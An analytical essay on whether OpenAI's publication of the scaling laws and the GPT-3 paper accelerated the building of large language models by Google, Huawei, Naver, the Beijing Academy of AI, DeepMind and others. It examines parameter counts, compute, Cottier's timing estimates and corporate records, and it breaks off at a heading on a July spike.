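People who describe a race to add parameters usually point to six language models: Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG, Switch Transformer, PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. Their parameter counts rise about 200-fold in 21 months. The table gives basic facts about each model and shows how its developers used OpenAI's two papers.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Type | Training tokens or compute | Use of the scaling laws | Use of GPT-3 |
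|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia) | September 2019 | 8.3 billion | Dense | 157 billion tokens | None: came out earlier | None: came out earlier |
| Turing-NLG (Microsoft) | February 2020 | 17 billion | Dense | 157 billion tokens | Appeals to a general trend instead | None: came out earlier |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Mixture-of-experts | At most about 8 × 10²² FLOP | Cited as a reason to add parameters | Cited as an effective but costly dense model |
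| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | April 2021 | 207 billion | Dense | Unclear | Not cited | Cited as the model to match in Chinese |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | May 2021; paper in September | 204 billion announced, 82 billion in the paper | Dense | 150 to 300 billion tokens for the 82 billion model | Cited to confirm a result | Cited as the design to adapt for Korean |
| Wudao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence) | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Mixture-of-experts | Unknown | Unknown: launched at a conference | Unknown: launched at a conference |

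Most of the 200-fold rise in parameter count comes from listing two mixture-of-experts models, Switch Transformer and Wudao 2.0, alongside dense ones. Mixture-of-experts models take less compute to train than dense models with the same number of parameters. Among the dense models, only PanGu-α and the announced version of HyperCLOVA are larger than GPT-3, both by less than a fifth.

Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG are not evidence that publication had an effect, because both projects began before the scaling-law paper came out. If anything, they are evidence that shared code had one, since Shoeybi and colleagues released the code for Megatron-LM, and Microsoft and Naver later built on it.

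### What a citation can show

A citation shows that researchers knew about a paper by the time they wrote up their own work. Research papers usually open with a survey of related results, and a 2021 paper on large language models would look odd if it didn't cite GPT-3. The people who write a paper are also often not the people who approved the project's budget.

In the HyperCLOVA paper, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) cite the scaling laws to say that they saw the same pattern in their own models. They could have built the same models if OpenAI had never published the laws. But they took their network design from the GPT-3 paper and chose model sizes that fell between the ones OpenAI had tested, so without that paper they would have had to plan a different project.

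The PanGu-α paper does not cite Kaplan and colleagues, but the scaling laws could still have influenced PanGu-α indirectly, because its developers modeled their work on GPT-3.

### Switch Transformer

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) acknowledge the scaling laws in *Switch Transformers* more directly than the developers of the other five models do. Their guiding principle was to give a model as many parameters as possible in a simple and computationally efficient way. They say Kaplan and colleagues recommend training large models on relatively little data. In the paper's 2022 revision, they write that, "heeding these results", they looked for a way to add parameters without adding computation for each example.

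They did this by replacing one part of a transformer layer, the feed-forward network, with many experts. The largest model, Switch-C, has 2,048 experts in each layer. Each token passes through a layer in four steps:

1. A small component called the router gives every expert a score, h, for that token.
2. The router turns the scores into probabilities. The probability for expert i is p_i = e^(h_i) / Σ e^(h_j), where the sum runs over all the experts.
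3. The token goes to the expert with the highest probability. The other 2,047 do no work on it.
4. The layer multiplies the expert's output by p_i.

The multiplication in the last step makes the output depend on the router's probabilities, so training can improve the router along with the experts. Google's 2017 mixture-of-experts model sent each word to several experts because its designers believed the router could learn only by comparing at least two. Fedus and colleagues found that one expert was enough, which reduced computation and communication between chips.

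Chips work best when each has a fixed amount to do, so every expert has a limit on how many tokens it can take. This capacity is the number of tokens in a batch divided by the number of experts, times a safety factor. With 1,000 tokens, 10 experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert can take 125 tokens. If the router sends 140 tokens to one expert, 15 of them skip the layer. Training adds a small penalty when the router favors some experts over others, and usually less than 1% of tokens skipped the layer.

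Comparing the Switch models with T5, Google's dense model from 2019, shows differences that parameter counts don't capture. T5-XXL is the largest T5 model, and Switch-XXL is a second large Switch model with fewer but bigger experts.

| Model | Parameters | Operations to process one passage | Loss after 500,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | 1.008 |
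| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | 1.043 |

Switch-C has more than 140 times as many parameters as T5-XXL but does about a seventh of the arithmetic. A dense T5 model that matched Switch-C's arithmetic would have about 1.6 billion parameters. Listing Switch-C's 1.6 trillion parameters next to GPT-3's 175 billion therefore compares how much the two models can store, not how much computation they do.

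The extra parameters were still useful. Switch-C reached a lower loss than T5-XXL with much less arithmetic. But Switch-XXL, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times the arithmetic, reached an even lower loss. It also scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 87.7 for Switch-C. Fedus and colleagues concluded that researchers did not yet understand well how parameters and arithmetic together affect performance after fine-tuning.

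Epoch AI estimates that training Switch-C took about a quarter as much compute as training GPT-3. The Switch Transformer paper's figures for arithmetic per passage of text imply a share closer to 1%, if Google used no more text than it had for T5. On either estimate, Switch Transformer did not set a new record for training compute.

Other developers knew that the parameter counts were not comparable. Nvidia and Microsoft's announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, described their model as the largest "monolithic" language model, which excluded mixture-of-experts models. The companies wrote that it was unclear whether each parameter in a mixture-of-experts model would contribute as much to performance.

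Switch Transformer is weak evidence that publication changed what Google built. It directly acknowledges the influence with the phrase "heeding these results," and its method of adding parameters without adding arithmetic is an extreme form of the shift toward parameters. But Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote it, had also worked on the 2017 model, whose developers were already aiming for a trillion parameters, so the scaling laws gave Google's researchers a better argument for a goal they already had.

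GPT-3 may even have slowed work on mixture-of-experts models. Fedus and colleagues thought the "massive success of scaling dense models" had weakened the motivation to try them. If so, publishing GPT-3 encouraged some developers to build dense models when they might otherwise have looked for ways to add parameters with less compute.

### PanGu-α

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) named GPT-3 as their reason for building PanGu-α. They wrote in *PanGu-α* that GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's restricted online service and that OpenAI had trained it mainly on English. They proposed a very large Chinese model "to promote the public research" of such models. Huawei, Peking University and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, supported their work.

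They also followed GPT-3 in practical matters. They chose a model that predicts the next token partly because of GPT-3, since they worried other designs might not train reliably at hundreds of billions of parameters. They used OpenAI's method for filtering out low-quality documents, and they tested their models with worked examples in the input, as Brown and colleagues had.

The timing of PanGu-α is consistent with a response to GPT-3. Another group published CPM, a similar Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters, in December 2020, and PanGu-α followed less than five months later with 207 billion. Its training text included web pages collected up to December 2020, so training on the full collection can't have begun before then, at least six months after the GPT-3 paper. The project could have started much earlier, because the team first had to reduce 80 terabytes of raw text to 1.1 terabytes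 and write software to divide the model among processors.

PanGu-α may also have been meant to demonstrate Huawei's own technology. The team trained it with Huawei's MindSpore software on the Ascend 910, a Huawei processor that competes with Nvidia's GPUs. Storing the model's parameters alone took about 750 gigabytes, but each processor had only 30 to 40 gigabytes of memory, so the team divided the model's 64 layers into 16 groups of four and spread each group over eight processors. One copy of the model therefore took up 128 processors, and the full cluster of 2,048 held 16 copies.

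A successful run on this scale would show customers that they could train a model of GPT-3's size without Nvidia's chips. Zeng and colleagues do not describe the project as an advertisement, but they published the MindSpore tools for dividing a model while still deciding how to give people access to PanGu-α itself. Nvidia had similarly used Megatron-LM in 2019 to demonstrate software for its own chips.

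PanGu-α was not fully trained, but a model doesn't need to be fully trained to demonstrate hardware. The loss was still falling when training ended, and Zeng and colleagues called the models "under-trained". Partway through the largest run, they moved half the processors to other experiments.

The gains from size were correspondingly small. On the same test text, the 207-billion-parameter model's loss was about 4% lower than the 13-billion-parameter model's. A model 16 times larger should have a loss about 19% lower by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, if it has enough text. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI fitted that formula to English text and the two PanGu-α models learned from different amounts of data. Going from 2.6 to 13 billion parameters also reduced the loss by less than the formula predicts, so the largest model may not have been the only one that needed more training.

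Zeng and colleagues also tested the largest model less thoroughly than the smaller ones. They reported scores on standard Chinese tasks, such as answering questions and classifying news, only for the models with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. For the largest, they reported the loss and samples of its writing, including poems, summaries and fiction. In September 2021, five months after the announcement, Kim and colleagues still described the largest model as "on-going work".

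PanGu-α is strong evidence that GPT-3 led others to build models of its size. The developers gave GPT-3 as their reason, used its methods and aimed for slightly more parameters. Huawei's interest in promoting its processors explains why it would pay for a large training run, but not why the model should have about 200 billion parameters when the best-known Chinese model of this type had fewer than 3 billion. PanGu-α is much weaker evidence that publication led to better models or more training compute, because the team stopped training before the model had learned all it could.

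### HyperCLOVA

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021 with 204 billion parameters. Most lists comparing model sizes use that number. The largest of the eight models in the HyperCLOVA paper, published that September, has 82 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as GPT-3.

Kim and colleagues gave three reasons for building their own version of GPT-3. The first was that about 93% of GPT-3's training text was English and less than 0.02% was Korean. Naver could draw on its own services for Korean text, and it assembled 562 billion tokens, about half of them from blogs. Korean also adds endings and particles to words in ways that English does not, so the team designed a new method for dividing text into tokens, which improved most results in tests on a smaller model.

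The second reason was cost, since a company that plans to run a model every day wants to know how small it can be. Kim and colleagues said OpenAI had thoroughly analyzed its models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters but had no model in between. They trained models with 39 billion and 82 billion parameters to fill the gap, so that each of the four models is two to three times the size of the one before.

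The third reason was a method called prompt tuning, which uses training to find a better input without changing the model's parameters. It requires access to the model's internals, which customers of OpenAI's service did not have. On a test of whether Korean film reviews were positive, the 39-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% with worked examples and 93.0% with prompt tuning. With worked examples, the 82-billion-parameter model scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the smaller one. The larger model gained more on other tasks, but results like these give a company a reason to improve how it uses a model before it pays for a bigger one.

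Naver also had products in mind. Its staff used HyperCLOVA to build chatbots with particular personalities, write test questions for customer-service software and write titles for sales events. An event designer could get usable titles after preparing five examples, which took less than ten minutes. Kim and colleagues thought the main commercial attraction was that people who couldn't program could build a working prototype without a team of specialists.

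Naver ran most of its experiments on a version of the 82-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens. That is 1.8 tokens per parameter, close to GPT-3's 1.7. Naver's own service used versions trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. By the usual formula, training the 82-billion-parameter model took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute with 150 billion tokens and about half with 300 billion. The shorter training run took 13.4 days on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. The A100 was new in May 2020, so Naver almost certainly trained the model after the GPT-3 paper came out.

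HyperCLOVA is strong evidence that the GPT-3 paper shaped other developers' projects. Naver drew on the paper for a network design, the range of model sizes to explore and a way of using one model for many tasks. But the paper led Naver's researchers to study models smaller than GPT-3. Judging by what they published, HyperCLOVA is a case of large language models spreading to a new country and language without getting larger.

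### Wudao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-funded research institute, launched Wudao 2.0 at its annual conference in June 2021, and its main claim for the model was size. AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021) quotes Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who led the project, calling it China's first model on the scale of a trillion parameters and the largest in the world. The model could write poems, imitate conversation and interpret pictures.

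The academy compared Wudao 2.0 with Google's work more than with OpenAI's. According to *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, the academy said it had broken the record of 1.6 trillion parameters set by Google's Switch Transformer. Wudao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion, about 9% more.

Wudao 2.0 and Switch Transformer were both mixture-of-experts models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) put Wudao in the same category as Switch Transformer in *Yuan 1.0*, a paper on another Chinese language model, and said the experts in such models had up to 10 billion parameters each. If that was true of Wudao 2.0, the model may have done far less arithmetic per token than GPT-3, despite having ten times as many parameters.

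The project's supporting work is better documented than the 1.75 trillion figure. *Large Language Models for Chinese*, an overview of the Wudao family, describes FastMoE, a method for training mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters, and a two-terabyte collection of Chinese text. It also describes several smaller models, including Wen Hui, a text generator with 11.3 billion parameters. This work shows that the academy had the tools to build a trillion-parameter model, but not how long it trained the largest one, on how much text, or how that model compared with a good dense model.

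Accounts of the project's purpose put national standing first. The same overview says the academy was founded in 2018 to help the government make China the global center of AI. Coco Feng, reporting on the launch for the *South China Morning Post*, connected the model with China's efforts to become more competitive in technology and said more than 100 scientists had worked on it. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reports that senior members of the academy, at least, believed they were in a race.

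The academy was founded two years before GPT-3, so OpenAI's papers can't explain why China wanted a leading AI laboratory, but they could have influenced what the laboratory built. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* dates the first Wudao model to early 2021, which leaves more than half a year after the GPT-3 paper to plan and train it. That timing doesn't show influence, though, and the launch of Wudao 2.0 was a response to Google's record. Wudao 2.0 is good evidence that parameter counts had become a matter of prestige by mid-2021, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's publications had an effect and no evidence about training compute.

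### Language and national prestige

Three of the four later models came from China or South Korea. Their developers wanted models that worked well in their own languages, or wanted their country or company to be among the leaders. They would have had these reasons without GPT-3, so one could conclude that they would have built large models anyway.

But neither motive determines how large a model should be. Developers had been making national versions of English models for years. Kim and colleagues list French, Dutch and Vietnamese counterparts of Google's BERT and its relatives, all built even though anyone could download multilingual models. BERT had at most 336 million parameters, and its counterparts were roughly similar in size. If GPT-3 had stayed secret, Chinese and Korean developers would probably still have copied the best English models they knew about, which in mid-2020 had between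 10 and 20 billion parameters.

The same goes for prestige, because an institute that wants the record for model size needs only to beat the published one. PanGu-α modestly exceeded OpenAI's parameter count, and Wudao 2.0 modestly exceeded Google's. A developer seeking the record also has little reason to use extra compute on training that wouldn't raise the parameter count.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, called the trend "model diffusion". VentureBeat, reporting on Wudao 2.0, explained the term as several states and companies each developing GPT-3-style models. Besides HyperCLOVA, it mentioned smaller systems from Sberbank in Russia and LightOn in France. Diffusion adds competitors, which could speed up later progress, but it doesn't necessarily make the world's largest model any larger. The national-language models are therefore better evidence that more developers joined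 the race than that the leaders moved faster.

### Four other dense models

The usual list leaves out several dense models that are more comparable with GPT-3. Their developers' stated motives vary.

AI21 Labs presented Jurassic-1 as a rival to GPT-3, compared the two models throughout its paper, and sold access to Jurassic-1 much as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The models are nearly identical in size, which is strong evidence that AI21 Labs set out to match GPT-3.

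Nvidia and Microsoft said the gains others had seen from larger models "compelled" them to continue the trend with Megatron-Turing NLG. GPT-3 was the most impressive of those earlier results, and they compared their model's size with GPT-3's. But both companies had been building larger models since 2019, so Megatron-Turing NLG is only weak evidence that the GPT-3 paper changed their plans.

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, introduced Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. Wu and colleagues, who built it, cited Kaplan and colleagues' finding that transformers improve steadily with scale, and described GPT-3 as a milestone in using one model for many tasks. They said the cost of training such models put them out of most researchers' reach, and offered a way to reduce it. They chose the number and width of the model's layers partly to keep GPUs busy, since GPUs spend less time waiting for one another's results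 when a model has fewer, wider layers.

Yuan 1.0 also shows that a model can break a size record without using more compute. It had 245.7 billion parameters, 40% more than GPT-3, but Inspur trained it on only 180 billion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 16% less than GPT-3. Inspur trained two smaller models, with 13 billion parameters each, on 300 billion tokens. It had collected five terabytes of Chinese text, more than enough to train the largest model without repeating any, so a shortage of text doesn't explain why that model was trained on fewer tokens. Yuan 1.0 is strong evidence that developers wanted to exceed GPT-3's parameter count.

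Google described PaLM, published in April 2022, as a study of how scale affects few-shot learning, the method that the GPT-3 paper had made prominent. It was also the first large test of Pathways, Google's new software for training one model across thousands of chips. PaLM used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so unlike most of the models cited as evidence, it was a real increase in scale. But it came almost two years after the GPT-3 paper, from a company with its own chips, its own research on scaling and a plan for trillion-parameter models that dated from 2017. The GPT-3 paper clearly influenced what Google measured, but PaLM is weak evidence that it also influenced how much Google spent.

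## How long it would have taken without publication

Growth trends can't show when other developers would have built a model like GPT-3 if OpenAI hadn't published its work. Ben Cottier tried to estimate this in his study for Rethink Priorities, using compute trends and correspondence with people who had worked on large language models. He estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% interval: 5 to 17 months), and that it brought forward Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months).

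The 11-month figure measures how far ahead of expectations OpenAI was, which would have been the same if it had trained GPT-3 in secret. The six-month estimate matters more for whether publication sped up the race, because it measures the effect on OpenAI's two richest rivals. Cottier also estimates, with the same interval, that another developer would have needed six months to discover the scaling laws or match GPT-3 if OpenAI had not published.

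### Eleven months ahead of expectations

Using Epoch AI's data, Cottier drew trend lines through the training compute of models published before GPT-3 and extended each line until it reached GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The forecasts ranged from nine months to more than six years after GPT-3's publication, depending on which systems the line included.

| Trend line | Months after GPT-3 | Weight | Weighted months |
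|---|---|---|---|
| Language models since about 2010 | 17 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Language models, recent years only | 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| All AI systems, recent years only | 75 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| All AI systems since about 2010 | 33 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Unusually large systems only | 22 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Weighted average | | | 24.9 |

Most of these lines predict when an average system will use as much compute as GPT-3, but the largest systems reach that level sooner. Cottier therefore thought 25 months was probably too long and gave it a weight of only 0.3.

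His second estimate allowed for this. Language models that used about ten times as much compute as the trend line predicted were fairly common, and Google's chatbot Meena was one of them. Cottier looked up when the line would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, and found that it would do so in late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He gave this estimate a weight of 0.5. The remaining 0.2 went to the opinion of an unnamed researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories toward large models about a year early. Together these give:

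0.3 × 24.9 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The average-trend estimate accounts for 7.5 of the 11 months, although Cottier considered the two-month estimate closer to what he wanted to measure. Other reasonable choices change the result considerably.

| Change to the calculation | Result in months |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Leave out the 75-month forecast | 9 |
| Use only the two language-model trends in the first estimate | 8 |
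| Leave out the first estimate entirely | 5 |
| Count a model as expected at 3 times the trend line instead of 10 | 15 |

The interval of 5 to 17 months is also too narrow. Cottier gave each of the three estimates a margin of ten months either way, which is the standard deviation of the four less extreme forecasts. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval needs a margin of about 1.6 standard deviations, or 16 months. He then combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, which shrank the margin to about six months (10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²)). But the first two estimates use the same data, so they are likely to be wrong in the same direction. Cottier acknowledged that this should widen the interval.

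A simpler estimate starts from the record holders just before GPT-3. GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute as Meena, which Google published in January 2020. If compute for the largest models was growing fivefold to tenfold a year, someone should have reached GPT-3's level between July and September 2020, so OpenAI was at most about four months early. OpenAI was further ahead in model size. Dense models had grown elevenfold in the year before Turing-NLG, and at that pace a model with 175 billion parameters would have appeared in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3.

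### From eleven months to six

Cottier started from the 11 months when estimating how much GPT-3 had sped up Google and DeepMind, then used his judgment to lower the figure to six. One reason was that a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising. Another was that Cottier thought his trend lines did not fully reflect the largest developers' growing interest in language models since 2018, when OpenAI published its first GPT and Google published BERT. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google and DeepMind had been planning in 2020.

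Iulia Turc, an engineer who had worked with models such as BERT at Google Research, told Cottier that GPT-3 was "impressive from an engineering point of view" but not surprising. Turc thought somebody else would inevitably have reached the same scale, but could not say when. Turc also thought Google had the resources to do it before OpenAI but might not have made it a priority. This is weaker evidence for a short delay than it first appears, because researchers who expect a larger model to work may still be unable to get the money to train one.

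Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that people who later worked on DeepMind's Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted the models for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. But GPT-3 "did add an organizational push," Irving said. On this account, DeepMind would have built a large language model without GPT-3, but later.

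Irving did not say how much later, or whether the push came from the paper, the publicity that followed, or what people at DeepMind had heard privately. Developers at leading laboratories told Cottier informally that information about unpublished work sometimes leaks between laboratories. The six months may therefore include some effect that GPT-3 would have had even if OpenAI had never published the paper.

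The unnamed researcher who suggested a year called the effect "a bit hard to know for sure". The researcher said other groups were training larger models every few months and getting better results, but not everyone saw that scale was the main reason. Cottier used this remark to calculate the 11-month figure and as evidence for the six-month figure, so the two are not independent.

If publication brought models forward by six months, the effect would be hard to detect in data on published models. Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest model at any given time would have used about 2.2 times as much compute as it would have without publication. That difference is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's compute estimates. An 18-month effect, at the top of Cottier's range, would be easier to see because it would multiply compute by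 11.

### The year of silence

In August 2020, 86 days after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern Branwen pointed out that nobody had announced a new dense model even as large as Turing-NLG, let alone GPT-3. The first model from another developer to meet Cottier's definition of "GPT-3-like" was Naver's HyperCLOVA, in May 2021. PanGu-α had come out a month earlier, but Cottier does not list it.

Cottier takes this gap as a sign that no other developer had been close to building its own GPT-3. A rival that had nearly finished in May 2020 would probably have published within a few months. A year was also long enough to build such a model from scratch. Meta later took only 78 days from starting work on OPT-175B to finish training it, and another four months to publish it.

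At Meta's pace, a developer that started on the day the GPT-3 paper came out would have published in mid-December 2020. Developers in 2020 would probably have been slower, since Meta had two more years of published methods and free software to use. The pandemic may also have delayed them. Branwen's 86 days are therefore too short to show how rivals reacted to GPT-3, though they suggest that nobody was about to announce a similar model.

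OpenAI's staff had worried that someone else would publish first. One told Toby Shevlane that delaying the GPT-3 paper had been nerve-racking, because losing that race would have been very damaging. Cottier thinks OpenAI may well have published earlier than it needed to in order to be first, but says he lacks the evidence to be confident.

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020, but did not announce it until 8 December 2021, in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021). Fortune (2021), covering the announcement, noted that other companies had also built very large language models. Because of the delay, anyone following the news would have thought DeepMind was a year further behind than it was.

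Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Irving said DeepMind had kept the model's parameters, code and data private to limit the spread of things that could cause harm, and Cottier guesses that DeepMind delayed the paper for the same reason. Google may also have held back PaLM for a couple of months, according to a staff member at an AI company, who gave no reason.

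These delays weaken Cottier's argument that no rival was close. He thought it was less than 50% likely that another developer had a model like GPT-3 in May 2020 and held it back to make the work more original. He reasoned that the extra work should have taken under six months, and no such paper appeared in that time. But DeepMind held back a finished model for a year, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of what developers had already trained.

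DeepMind itself was probably not that close in May 2020. It started training Gopher more than five months after the GPT-3 paper, which was enough time to plan the run in response. It also used the same number of training tokens as OpenAI, so it probably settled the details after reading the paper, although the wider project had begun earlier.

The dates of these models also provide a rough test of the six-month estimate. If GPT-3 came 11 months early, experts would otherwise have expected a model of its scale in April 2021. HyperCLOVA came out in May 2021, and DeepMind could have published Gopher that March. Rivals therefore reached GPT-3's scale at about the time the old trend predicted, which suggests that publication did little to speed them up. But Gopher does look early given its compute, which Cottier puts at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1.9 times GPT-3's. The language-model trend would have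 taken about four more months to reach that level, so DeepMind was perhaps five months ahead of the trend, which is close to Cottier's estimate.

The expected date is too uncertain for this comparison to show how large the effect was. Chip shortages and the pandemic could also have slowed rivals relative to the old trend, offsetting some or all of any speedup from publication.

### What DeepMind and Google have said since

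Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3. Rethink Priorities says the companies seemed not to have realized how useful such models were or how predictable the gains from scaling were.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, doubted language models for two reasons. He thought a machine had to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to understand things such as weight. He also thought human behavior was far too varied for a collection of text to capture. Mallaby, in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about DeepMind, quotes Hassabis as saying he would have expected a model trained on trillions of words to be "pathetic". A scaling law predicts only the loss, so it could not have resolved either doubt, and Hassabis would have needed to see a working model.

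*Book review* quotes a passage from Mallaby's book saying that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated scaling laws around 2019.

A former DeepMind employee puts more weight on incentives in the essay *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*. The writer says DeepMind clearly had the skill and resources. But it had made its name on problems with a clear goal, such as winning at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins. GPT-3 had no such goal, and nobody knew in advance how much training would be enough. The writer thinks a laboratory that values papers in leading journals was unlikely to spend heavily on a project that might not produce one.

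These accounts make a delay of more than six months at DeepMind easier to believe. But they mostly describe the laboratory's leaders and culture, and Irving's colleagues had started scaling up language models despite both. None gives the date when DeepMind approved the money for Gopher, which would be the most useful fact.

According to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, DeepMind made language models its main business only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanded the change. DeepMind had already built Gopher and Chinchilla by then. GPT-3 may have helped a large research project get approval, but it did not lead Google to reorganize DeepMind around language models.

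In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a 2025 talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin criticized the company's record in the years after it published the transformer. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying that Google "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He added that the company was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things", and that OpenAI "ran with it".

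Brin's account suggests that Google would have been slow to build its own GPT-3, but it is limited evidence. Fear of embarrassment better explains why Google didn't release a chatbot than why it didn't train a larger model, since Google had trained Meena, which held the compute record until GPT-3. According to *Book review*, Brin was not closely involved in running the company in those years. He also did not say whether the GPT-3 paper changed Google's plans.

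### Microsoft's change of plan

The best-documented change of plan was Microsoft's, which came before OpenAI published either paper. Many of the records became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of them. In early 2018, Microsoft's executives saw little reason to spend more on OpenAI. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI without seeing "any immediate breakthrough".

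By June 2019 they had changed their minds. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked into how far ahead Google was in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to the chief financial officer as a good explanation of why he wanted to invest in OpenAI. It first became public in an antitrust case against Google. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, saw it as a sign of how much both Google and OpenAI had frightened Microsoft.

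That month Scott and the finance chief asked Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion investment. Their memo became an exhibit in the case, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire reported from the trial that Scott warned Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. He wrote that building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". Gates wanted Microsoft to do the work itself, but Nadella and Scott had decided that OpenAI's research on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

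Microsoft was therefore already racing Google in mid-2019, seven months before the scaling-law paper. The documents also suggest that Microsoft would have struggled to build a model like GPT-3 quickly without OpenAI's help, even though it had the money.

These records are incomplete. Musk's lawyers selected many of them to support claims about OpenAI's nonprofit status, and executives asking for a billion dollars have a reason to stress the danger of falling behind. The documents also contain little about what Google and DeepMind were planning, which is what Cottier most needed to know.

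The trial evidence may also affect the estimate that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months. Cottier guessed that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. GeekWire reports that OpenAI trained it on a supercomputer that OpenAI and Microsoft built within six months of their July 2019 deal. If building it took most of those six months, training must have ended later than Cottier thought, and OpenAI delayed the paper by less than four months.

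### Waiting for cheaper compute

Even without GPT-3, falling costs would eventually have made a model of its size a routine purchase. Branwen made his remark about the 86 days while arguing with another commenter over how long that would take. The commenter expected companies to reach GPT-3's scale one paper at a time, at most "a handful of years" after OpenAI. Branwen replied that a few years could decide who got there first.

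Branwen also argued that a large experiment needs both money and conviction, so developers with little conviction wait until it is cheap. Branwen's example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Many companies could have paid for something like it years earlier, but nobody tried until the compute cost about $1,000.

The same reasoning gives a rough upper limit for GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and that OPT-175B's, two years later, cost about a seventh as much. At GPT-3's price per operation, Google would have paid about $4 million to train Meena. If Google had refused to spend more than that on one model, it could still have afforded to train a model like GPT-3 by about mid-2021. A company willing to spend only what T5 would have cost at that price, a little over $1 million, would have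 had to wait until the second half of 2022.

These dates are based on the assumption that costs fell steadily and would have fallen as fast without publication. But costs drop suddenly when new chips arrive, and Meta saved money partly by using methods that others had published. Even with these limits in the calculation, a delay of much more than 18 months seems very unlikely for Google, because by then it would have needed no more conviction than it had already shown with Meena.

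For smaller developers such as EleutherAI, the date depended mainly on when they could get enough chips. Sid Black, a lead contributor to EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3, told Cottier there was a 40 to 50% chance that the group had the necessary skill and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was probably too optimistic.

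## Which release mattered: the laws, the GPT-3 paper or the public demonstrations

Cottier's estimates largely treat GPT-3 and the research behind it as a single event, but outsiders learned about them in three stages. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in late May, and in mid-July people with access to the model began showing what it could do. If one of these did most to speed up rivals, OpenAI could have held it back and still released the others.

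### Four months, then seven weeks

The scaling laws had been public for only four months when the GPT-3 paper came out. Cottier thinks a developer that already had a model like GPT-2 could just about have built its own GPT-3 in that time, with two months to prepare, one to train and one to test and publish. But he concedes that a month is probably too short for testing and publishing, which took Meta four months with OPT-175B. The lack of a rival model by May 2020 therefore doesn't show that the laws had no effect.

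The paper and the demonstrations are even harder to separate by date. They came about seven weeks apart, and rivals took about a year to publish models of GPT-3's size. A developer that started work in August 2020 could have been responding to either.

People who knew about the laws before they saw GPT-3, some of whom worked at OpenAI, provide better evidence. According to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out the laws in 2019, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". The laws therefore helped to justify at least one very expensive model, but inside OpenAI and before publication.

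Gwern Branwen had read the published laws and still had doubts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen says that models such as Meena, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG had seemed to show the gains from scale tailing off, despite the scaling papers. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. If the laws alone couldn't convince someone so interested in scale, they probably convinced few of the managers who controlled research budgets.

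### The spike in July

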